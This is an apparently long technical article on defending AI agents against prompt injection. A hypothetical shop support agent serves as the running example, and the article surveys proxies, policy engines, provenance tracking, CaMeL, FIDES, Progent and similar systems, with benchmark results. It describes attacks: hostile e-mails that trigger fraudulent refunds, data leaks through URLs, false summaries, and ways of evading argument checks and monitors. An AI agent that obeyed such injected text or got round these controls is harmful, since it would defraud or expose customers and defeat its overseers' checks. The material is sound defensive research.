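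A person cannot properly review 1,000 requests a day, even though software can easily issue that many tokens. If Mira spent 30 seconds approving each session, she would need more than eight hours a day. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the likely result with attacks that flood people with login prompts until they approve one without looking. An agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow", and the approval then provides neither security nor a meaningful record of consent.

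Automatic per-task grants avoid the clicking, but something has to translate each task into permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their GitLab example with a second request, to summarise issue 745. By then the agent has read page text that a stranger may have written. Clearing the context before setting new permissions is secure, but the agent loses its earlier work. Keeping the context raises the risk that the stranger's text will influence them.

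The shop has an easier job because its tasks are similar. When a logged-in customer opens a complaint about order 4417, the ticket system could request a token that allows refunds only on that order, up to its price, before the model reads the message. A hostile message then could not trigger refunds on other people's orders. A customer who mentions a second order halfway through would need a new grant, and the shop would have to build and maintain the link between its ticket system and its authorisation server. The attacker who falsely reports a broken lamp would still get a token that allows a refund on that order.

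## What does an enforcing proxy add to scoped authorisation?

Mira's token lists the kinds of action the support agent may take, but it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent pays in a day or whom the agent writes to. An enforcing proxy, which checks every call before it reaches a tool, can enforce such limits. It can inspect each call's arguments and record earlier calls, so its rules can be much more specific than a list of scopes.

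### One call through the proxy

Suppose the agent has read the complaint about the broken lamp and proposes a 35-euro refund on order 4417. The call goes through six steps:

1. The proxy intercepts the call. The agent's runtime has only the proxy's address, with no direct connection to the payment system.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and the user it acts for, using the same token checks as a tool server. It also asks the ticket system whose ticket the agent is working on.
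3. It sends the tool's name, the arguments and any other facts the rules need, such as the number of refunds paid today, to a policy engine, which is software that evaluates rules.
4. The engine decides whether to allow the refund, refuse it or hold it for a person. After a refusal, the agent gets an error message and can try something else or hand the case to staff.
5. If the engine allows the refund, the proxy attaches the payment system's credential and forwards the call.
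6. The proxy logs the call, the decision and the rule behind it. It logs refused calls too.

In step 2, the customer's identity has to come from the ticket system. If the model supplied it, a hostile e-mail could change it.

Step 5 is called credential brokering. The agent's runtime already kept Mira's token away from the model, but with brokering the agent's machine doesn't hold the payment credential either. This matters most for agents that can run code or read files, because a hijacked agent could otherwise find the credential and call the payment system directly. But the proxy holds the credentials for every tool, so an intruder who takes it over gets all of them.

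### A policy for the support agent

The shop's policy could be very short:

- Refuse any call that no rule below allows.
- Allow the agent to read the ticket, look up orders and write a summary for staff.
- Allow a refund if it goes to the original payment method, is at most 100 euros, and is one of the first 20 that day.
- Allow an e-mail only if the ticket's sender is the sole recipient.

The default refusal blocks the account deletion (a), although no rule mentions deletion. It also covers future tools. If a developer connects the agent to the courier's system, the agent cannot redirect parcels until somebody writes a rule that allows it.

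The refund rule limits the shop's loss to 2,000 euros a day. With only the 100-euro ceiling, an attacker who hijacked all 1,000 daily sessions could take up to 100,000 euros at one refund per session. The rule also prevents the attacker from having another customer's order refunded to the attacker's card. It doesn't prevent the fraudulent refund (b), because the attacker paid for that order and a refund to the original payment method still reaches them.

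A daily limit can also hurt honest customers, because an attacker who triggers 20 refunds early in the day uses up the whole allowance. The proxy should therefore hold any further refunds for a person to review instead of refusing them. The shop should also set the limit from its own records, since with 1,000 sessions a day it may well owe honest customers more than 20 refunds.

The e-mail rule blocks sending another customer's address to an outsider (c) only if the outsider is a third party. But the attacker is the ticket's sender, and could ask for the address in the reply. To prevent this, the proxy would also have to limit order lookups to the sender's own orders. An attacker might then forge the victim's e-mail address as the sender's to get the lookup allowed, but the e-mail rule would ensure that the reply went to the victim, as long as the proxy ignored any separate reply address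 in the e-mail.

No rule about arguments can stop the false summary (d). Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) found the same in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a small study of such policies. The attacks that got past the strictest policy mostly put false content in a permitted report or a phishing link in a permitted e-mail, and they conclude that more argument checks would not help.

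The shop doesn't need to write its own policy engine. Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, and Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine, both take a description of a request and return a decision. Neither keeps a running count of refunds, so the proxy has to supply it and reserve a place in the count before sending each payment. Otherwise, if two refunds arrived together, the proxy could check both against a count of 19, and the shop would pay 21 refunds.

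### Three requirements from 1972

In computer security, a reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues take three requirements for it from a 1972 US Air Force study by J. P. Anderson. The system must always invoke the monitor, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A proxy can fail to meet any of these requirements.

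A second route to the resource breaks the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. If a developer once gave the agent a direct database connection for testing, a hijacked agent can use it to read every customer's address without the proxy logging it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in its own system for controlling agents' tool use. Its proxy works with existing agent products but cannot check their built-in tools, because those calls never pass through it. Another version, which developers add to the agent's own code, does cover built-in tools. The shop could close most second routes by making its database and payment system accept connections only from the proxy.

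The data that a proxy's rules check needs as much protection as the rules, because an agent that can change the data can get around the rules without access to the proxy. The e-mail rule, for example, compares the recipient with the ticket's sender. If the agent also has a tool for editing tickets, a hijacked agent can change the sender and then send an e-mail that the rule allows.

An outdated allowlist creates a similar problem. If the policy allows the agent to send data to a supplier's domain and the supplier lets the registration lapse, a stranger can buy the domain and receive the data, even though the policy hasn't changed. Each allowlist entry needs someone responsible for it and a review date.

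The monitor must be small enough to verify, which is hard to achieve when a permitted command can do more than its name suggests. A rule that lets an agent run Python scripts is one line long, but it allows anything a script can do. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such functions "almighty tools" in *Sapien*, a Google paper on policies for agents. In one of their two benchmarks, they barred every agent from a tool that runs arbitrary Python. They also required their policies to restrict the terminal to specific commands, such as the text-search program `grep`.

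An ordinary-looking argument can satisfy a rule and still do what the rule was meant to prevent. A rule might check only that an e-mail address ends in the shop's domain name, and so accept a stranger's domain that ends in the same letters. It might check the first recipient and miss a second in the same field. A file path can start in a permitted folder and then lead out of it. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 attack variants, many using tricks like these, and ran them against four increasingly strict policies.

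| Policy | Attack variants it would allow, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 18 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the user's task, plus a rule on where confidential data may go | 1 |

They chose the variants themselves, so the percentages would differ for real attackers. The gap between 18 and 6 is still informative, because both policies check arguments and differ mainly in how carefully the checks were written. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the two policies were indistinguishable against attackers who didn't vary their arguments. A shop that tested its proxy with only a few obvious attacks might not notice that its checks were weak.

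### A language model or a tired person as judge

Some rules are hard to write as code. For example, the shop might want to refuse any e-mail that contains another customer's details, and a language model could judge that better than a list of patterns. But an attacker may have influenced the text the model reads, and could use it to manipulate the model's judgement. Nobody can verify how the model will respond to every possible text.

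*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compared fixed policies with policies that a language model selects. If a fixed policy is sound, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among the actions the policy allows. When a model selected the policy, adaptive attackers succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios and never in the other three test suites.

Tiffany and colleagues use a model as judge in a less dangerous way, because their judge can only narrow what the fixed rules already allow. The shop's proxy would first use ordinary code to check that the e-mail goes only to the ticket's sender, and only then use a model to check whether the text mentions another customer. If the attacker fools the model, the shop is no worse off than with the fixed rule alone. The judge should also receive only the text it needs for its check, which gives an injection fewer ways to reach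 it.

A person who reviews held calls can also make mistakes. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially misses one bad call in ten, with no fixed policy to screen calls first. A fully hijacked agent that kept asking got a severe action approved in 92.6% of cases, even when the reviewer never tired. This follows largely from the assumed error rate, since the chance of wrongly approving at least one of 22 bad calls is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest having the proxy refuse automatically after a set number of held calls in one session. In the shop, this limit should rarely affect honest customers, because a complaint about a lamp shouldn't need more than one or two held calls.

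### Limits on outbound traffic

An agent can leak data without sending an e-mail, because opening a web page sends the page's URL to the server that hosts it. A hostile e-mail could tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with a customer's home address added to the end of the URL. The call looks like reading, but it delivers the home address to the attacker. A policy therefore has to restrict where the agent can connect, as well as whom it can write to.

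One method is a list of permitted domains. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows such a list in the settings for Codex, its coding agent. Developers can also restrict the type of web request, for instance by allowing Codex to fetch pages but not to submit data. That restriction would not stop the leak in the example, because the leak only requires fetching a page.

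ChatGPT's Safe Url lets the agent browse and acts only when data from the conversation is about to reach a third party. OpenAI says it also covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a tool for longer investigations. The protection depends on detecting that the data is sensitive and on the user reading the confirmation request.

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns off the connections themselves. It disables live web access, images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors and file downloads, among other features. The model can still browse pages cached on OpenAI's own network, so browsing sends no request to an attacker's server. OpenAI introduced the mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within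 them, remain available, and any that can send data out is a possible leak.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the mode "does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes". An injection in a cached page or an uploaded file can still affect the model's behaviour and the accuracy of its answer.

Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, but acknowledges that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

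The shop can also check outgoing text with ordinary code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers had planted the secrets, and code can easily search for known text. Addresses would be harder for the shop to filter, because a legitimate reply may need to include the customer's own.

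### Progent

The shop can write one policy because its agent always does the same job, but a personal assistant may be asked to pay a bill and then book a hotel. Progent therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the list of available tools. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent refuses any call that no rule covers. When it refuses a call, Progent can end the session, ask the user what to do, or return a message telling the agent to continue with the original task.

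The policy often has to change as the agent works. If a user asks for everything on a to-do list, Progent can't know which tools the agent will need until the agent has read the list. A language model therefore proposes updates after reading tool results, which may contain an injection. To control this, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update to P′ is a narrowing when

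A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If an update is a narrowing, the new policy allows no call that the old one refused, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. At the shop, lowering the refund limit from 100 to 35 euros after looking up the lamp's price would be a narrowing. Allowing e-mail to an outside address would be an expansion, and the solver would classify it as one even if the hostile e-mail had convinced the model that wrote the update.

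Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. In this test, they approved every policy expansion automatically to represent a careless user. With the first policy and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. It was zero when a person with good security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to check.

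These results come from AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The team also tried three kinds of adaptive attack, including an injected instruction to permit the attacker's tools, but these raised the attack success rate only marginally. However, Progent explicitly does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs or that only change the agent's text, so the team left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The shop's fraudulent refund and false summary also fall outside Progent's scope.

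The policy's quality also matters. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that hand-written policies remain error-prone, and that a hostile tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver can detect such a change, but someone still has to reject it.

### A repeat with a weaker model

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test in June 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as a harmless, already authorised step, in the hope that the policy writer would allow it.

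| Suite | Attack success without defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack without defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent reduced successful attacks to about a sixth of the undefended level. The office suite lowers all the attack averages because the undefended model never followed an injection there. In the banking and Slack suites alone, the rate fell from about 39% to 6%. The loss of usefulness was clearest in the office suite, where Progent had no successful attacks to prevent and still halved the number of completed tasks. Across the study, the defended agent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task as the undefended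 one, because it had to write and update policies.

The adaptive attack was designed to beat the defence, yet it succeeded less often than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues think its softer wording probably made the agent itself less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

The repeat tested one weak model against one attack template and has not been peer reviewed. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. Using the small model to write policies probably also contributed to the lost tasks, because Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o. The repeat supports the original finding that Progent stops most fixed attacks, but adds little evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

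### Later tests of Progent

Ma and colleagues ran a better adaptive test of Progent than the repeat, because their attacking software revised its injections according to what had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five of the ten defences they tested kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacker succeeded more often against four of those five, but not against Progent. However, it didn't know which defence it faced, so it could not deliberately target the policy writer.

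Unlike these adaptive tests, the one Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran in *AgentDyn* used a fixed attack and concentrated on whether defended agents can still do useful work. They built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that an agent cannot plan fully in advance. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

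With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on these tasks from 37.8% to 1.7%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 53.3% (32 tasks) to 6.7% (4 tasks). The drop was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 51.7% to 25.0%. Li and colleagues explain that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors accumulated over long tasks until it was blocking almost every useful tool. An agent without those tools can't do much for an attacker either, so the low attack success rate is partly due to the agent's failure to work.

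The team chose these older models because newer ones have probably seen the attack text in training. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes when writing the policy. The shop can avoid the problem because its tasks are similar enough for a person to write the policy once and test it on a month of recorded sessions. A fixed policy also needs no extra model calls.

### Attacks that use only permitted actions

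Narisetty and colleagues say the next experiment should test an attack that uses only tools the agent is already authorised to use. Tiffany and colleagues examined this case for Sapien, their own policy system. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy allowed and that achieved the attacker's goal. The result therefore doesn't depend on how persuasive an injection is or how well the agent's model resists it.

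Sapien also has a language model write a policy for each task, but its rules can refer to earlier calls and their results. For a request to refund the person who sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to read the list of transactions first. The agent can then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount listed. The shop's proxy could similarly require an order lookup before each refund and limit the refund to the price in the order.

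On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. Simple lists of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. The lists did well because many of AgentDojo's attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. The agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 user tasks than it did without a policy.

The second benchmark, Toolathlon, has longer tasks, and the team wrote attacks that use each task's own tools and data. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lists ruled out only 32.4% of 212 attacks. Sapien's more detailed policies ruled out 64.6%, which left more than a third of the attacks possible. One of the attacker's goals, very similar to the shop's false summary, was to change a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a summary of interviews.

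These figures assume that the policy is written only from the user's request and the tools' documentation, which an attacker cannot alter. The shop's agent doesn't fit that assumption well, because much of each task comes from a customer's e-mail. Sapien can write the remaining rules from such a text after the agent has read it. But if an attacker wrote the text, the rules will reflect what the attacker wants, and Tiffany and colleagues count such a policy as allowing every call.

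## Can permissions depend on where the data came from?

Suppose the proxy receives two calls, each for a 35-euro refund. The shop's own returns process prompted one, after a warehouse scan showed a broken lamp, and a stranger's e-mail prompted the other. A fixed policy has to treat them alike, because they differ only in what the agent read beforehand.

In provenance tracking, software around the model records where each piece of data came from and who could have written it, and the policy takes that record into account. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that any guarantee requires a record of this kind. A model might receive exactly the same text in two sessions, where a member of staff wrote it in one and an attacker in the other. A deterministic defence that considers only the text and the user's request must decide both cases the same way, so it will either allow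 the attacker's action or refuse the legitimate one.

### Dropping to the level of the source

One simple way to use provenance is the rule in the NCSC's post that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it processes. In David C's e-mail example, a model that reads messages from random outsiders should have no access to privileged tools, because those outsiders would have none.

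The idea goes back to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation. In Biba's model, every program and every file has an integrity level, which indicates how far the system trusts it. Under the "low-water-mark" version of the rule, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level:

new level of the program = min(current level of the program, level of the file)

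Under this rule, a payroll program that opens a file from the internet can no longer change the payroll records. Further reading can lower the program's level but never raise it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that LOMAC, a system from 2000 that brought the rule to ordinary computers, ran into a conflict between security and usefulness, because a program may need to read an untrusted file and still do privileged work afterwards.

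The support agent has this problem in every session. Later designs try to preserve the protection while still letting the agent issue refunds, mostly by keeping the customer's e-mail away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Separate models for reading and acting

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into a privileged model, which can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and gives the privileged model only variable names.

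At the shop, the privileged model would start with the shop's instructions and a ticket number. The controller fetches the e-mail, stores it as `$EMAIL` and passes that variable name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests that the quarantined model classify `$EMAIL` as "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other". The controller can check that the answer is one of those four labels, so it can safely pass it to the privileged model. If the answer is "damaged", the privileged model looks up the order on the ticket and pays the refund. The quarantined model can also draft a reply, which the controller sends without showing it to the privileged model.

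Even if a hostile e-mail took over the quarantined model completely, it could not get the account deleted (a). But it could make the model answer "damaged", which is enough to get the fraudulent refund (b).

Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

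In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao's *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* tested a looser version of Willison's design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. One agent read e-mails and wrote a summary but could not send anything. Another could send e-mail but saw only the summary. By contrast, Willison's design never lets the privileged model see free text from the quarantined one.

The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge that collected 461,640 submissions. Cheng and Tsao kept the successful ones and removed duplicates, which left 22,899. They ran these against a single agent using GPT-5 mini, and the 649 that worked became the test set. With the agents separated, 2 of the 649 attacks succeeded (0.31%). When a single agent converted each e-mail into a structured JSON summary, with fields such as sender and subject, 92 succeeded (14.18%). None succeeded when the two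 measures were combined.

Cheng and Tsao tested a fixed set of attacks that had not been designed to survive a summary and a second agent, and they did not test adaptive attacks. With both measures in place, injected content still reached the summary in 63.7% of cases, so an attacker who knew about the second agent could try to influence it through the summary. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well the defences work. Each of the 649 attacks had succeeded once, but a model's output varies between runs, so some would probably have failed on a second attempt without any defence.

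### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Even a strict dual-LLM design protects only the choice of actions. Suppose Mira asks an assistant to send a supplier the list of broken lamps, using the contact address in the supplier's last e-mail. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If the e-mail quotes an attacker's message, a line in that message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the plan but send the list to the attacker.

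CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this flaw. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Mira's request, the program might look like this:

```
mail = get_last_email(sender="supplier")
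address = ask_quarantined("Find the contact address", mail)
damage = get_damage_list()
send_email(recipient=address, body=damage)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the tags record which sources a value came from and who may read it. The quarantined model derived `address` from the e-mail, so its tags list the e-mail as a source. When the program reaches `send_email`, a policy checks the tags. If the recipient isn't a known, trusted address, CaMeL can ask Mira before sending. The planted line can change the value of `address` but can't add a step to the program.

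Because CaMeL writes its program first, it has to write code for tool output it has not yet seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, therefore added a description of the return format to every tool in its tests. The paper calls this a modest job that developers need to do only once for a given set of tools.

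A larger drawback is that CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent. To save computing time, the team had cut the planner's retry limit from ten to three. They cite CaMeL's original result as about 35%, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the gap.

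CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, output tokens rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105, while input tokens rose from 1.8 million to about 3 million. The planner accounted for most of the computing.

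CaMeL's security depends heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks switched off, and in one category of attack 138 of 141 injections succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In a comparison on small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite, the paper's own defence, let through none and completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost.

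### Labels that the system checks at each tool call

CaMeL's planner fixes its plan before it reads any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the model still chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

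Ordinary code combines the labels whenever the agent combines data. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A text derived from several records may go only to people who are allowed to read all of them. If Ms Berger and the staff may read Ms Berger's record, and the attacker and the staff may read the attacker's record, then the permitted readers of a reply that draws on both are

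{Berger, staff} ∩ {attacker, staff} = {staff}

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. It allows a consequential action, such as a refund, only if the decision to make the call and all the arguments come from trusted data. It allows an outgoing message only if every recipient is a permitted reader:

R ⊆ S

R is the set of recipients and S is the set of people who may read the message. This second rule would stop the leak of Ms Berger's address (c), even if the attacker asked for it to be sent in a reply to the attacker's own ticket. The shop wouldn't need a separate rule about which orders the agent may look up. A developer can also apply the integrity rule to only some arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting a message body that draws on a web search.

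A strict version of these rules would have the same problem as Biba. Nobody can trace how a language model mixes its inputs, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined labels of everything the model read. One untrusted e-mail in the context would then block every later consequential action. To prevent this, FIDES hides untrusted fields in variables and shows the model the rest. The support agent would see the order number and date from the shop's database, but only a variable name in place of the customer's message.

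The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model extract something from it. If the model opens the variable itself, the whole session counts as untrusted.

FIDES can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a choice such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The support agent could ask whether the e-mail reports a damaged item and pay a refund if the answer is yes. The agent stays useful and the attacker controls only one bit, but that bit is enough to obtain the fraudulent refund.

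### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES without policy checks, 21 still succeeded, because nothing prevented the model from opening a variable and continuing. With the checks, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but the team inspected them by hand, reclassified them and counted none.

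The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent finds along the way.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
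| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding untrusted text restored much of the performance lost to the checks in three of the four suites. Travel is the exception because its policy lets many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaves. The ordinary agent lost no performance there, while FIDES did worse because GPT-4o was bad at handling variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised the FIDES result for travel from 41% to 68%. More capable models may therefore reduce the losses caused by mishandled variables. They can't remove the losses caused by the policy, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks those tasks on purpose.

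An agent can complete a task without making a well-informed decision. In one banking task, the agent must change the password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In some runs, it saw the trusted amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the payment's description. This broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted it as a success.

FIDES also had unusually good labels in this test. The team marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's injection tasks used it, so every attack was certain to arrive in a correctly labelled field. A shop has no list of the attacks it will face, so it has to work out which fields a stranger can influence.

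### Using the permissions of everyone involved

FIDES needs somebody to decide what counts as trusted. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt avoid that by using the permissions an organisation has already assigned. Conflux keeps a list of all the people whose information influenced a proposed action, and allows the action only if every one of them could have taken it. If D is the set of people who influenced the action, and P(u) is the set of actions that person u may take, the agent may take only the actions in

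⋂ P(u), for all u in D

Conflux's rule is close to the NCSC's, but it tracks individuals instead of a single level. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. Because both influenced the update, Conflux allows it only if both may change the record. CaMeL would restrict what Ben's report could influence, whereas Conflux lets the report influence anything but limits the resulting action to what Ben could have done himself.

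An agent can keep more of its permissions by doing things in the right order. Conflux allows an action that only Ava may take if the agent performs it before opening Ben's report, but blocks it afterwards. This doesn't help with a refund, since the agent has to read the complaint before deciding whether to pay.

Conflux, like the NCSC's rule, would block the support agent's refunds unless the shop permitted customers to trigger refunds on their own orders. The fraudulent customer would then have that permission too.

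Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents any action that at least one of the people influencing it could not have taken themselves. The proof assumes, among other things, that the provenance record is complete and that every action is checked. The proof covers kinds of action, but not amounts or recipients, and separate rules handle messages. There is little practical evidence yet, because their AgentDojo runs only read data and so did not test whether Conflux stops a harmful action. They make no claim about how much useful work the agent could still do.

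### Short hints between two agents

In a July 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues describe a less strict approach called Twin Agent. An Explore Agent reads untrusted text, and a Safe Agent acts. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far and sends it only a hint about the next step, limited to 100 or 200 characters. A detector screens each hint for injections.

The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long. A length limit should therefore block most attacks and still let through a useful fact. The limit is adjustable, and in the team's tests, longer hints improved the agent's work but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

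The main test used 232 software bugs, with an attack planted in each bug report. An undefended agent with GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. Two agents that did not communicate stopped every attack but fixed no bugs, because the acting agent was never told what the bug was. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and also stopped every attack, at about twice the cost of the undefended agent. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of the tasks, about double CaMeL's result, and 0.1% of the attacks succeeded.

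Those attacks were fixed in advance, but Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack for the bug reports. They used software to search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, then put an instruction in the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy one of them word for word. The attack succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. When the team reran those 11 cases five times each, it never succeeded again. Success therefore depends largely on chance, but an attacker who can file many bug reports can try many times.

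Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee, and its assumption about length holds better for some attacks than for others. For example, "Lamp broken, refund order 9120" is only 30 characters long and looks exactly like the hint the Explore Agent should send for an honest complaint.

### When the record is wrong

All these designs fail if the provenance record is wrong. Suppose an employee pastes part of a customer's e-mail into an internal note. If the system records only the employee as the author, the customer's text becomes trusted, and an injection in it can trigger actions that the customer could not have requested directly. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this laundering. To prevent it, the record for a new document has to include every author whose text went into it, but copying through an ordinary clipboard loses that information.

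A correct sender address doesn't guarantee that an e-mail's contents can be trusted either. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC, a standard that lets mail servers check whether a message came from the domain it names. But an authentic e-mail from a supplier can still quote an attacker's text.

An attacker may not need to write anything. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a gateway that delivers one honest message and blocks another that contradicts it. The record correctly names the author of the delivered message but leaves out the attacker who controlled the gateway. At the shop, someone with access to the mail system could hold back the courier's report that a lamp arrived intact, and the refund would appear to rest entirely on reliable information.

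### Leaks and lies that pass the checks

FIDES controls where data goes but not everything an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an outsider claims to be writing for Ms Berger, and the agent sends a standard acknowledgement only if she has an open order. The acknowledgement contains nothing confidential, but its arrival reveals that she ordered something. Costa and colleagues accept such indirect leaks. To prevent them all, FIDES would have to forbid almost any call with an outwardly visible effect once the agent had read something confidential. Their guarantee also excludes side channels such as response timing.

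Misleading text is a larger problem for the shop. The isolated model that summarises a customer's e-mail can still follow instructions in it, and the false summary (d) then reaches the staff without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues describe an e-mail that makes the isolated model return an empty summary. They suggest that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but that would stop the agent from passing on any summary of a customer's e-mail. Willison points out that an attacker could also use the text to persuade the reader to help, for instance by copying an encoded passage into a website.

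The shop's software can at least use the labels to warn staff. It could mark the summary "based only on the customer's e-mail" and show the facts from the order database separately. The attacker can influence the wording of the summary but not the label. Staff would still have to decide whether to believe the summary.

### When a stranger's text has to drive the action

Many tasks require an agent to follow instructions in an outside text. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle such tasks, because they let the agent follow only the user's request. Their examples of these tasks include setting up software from the instructions in a configuration file.

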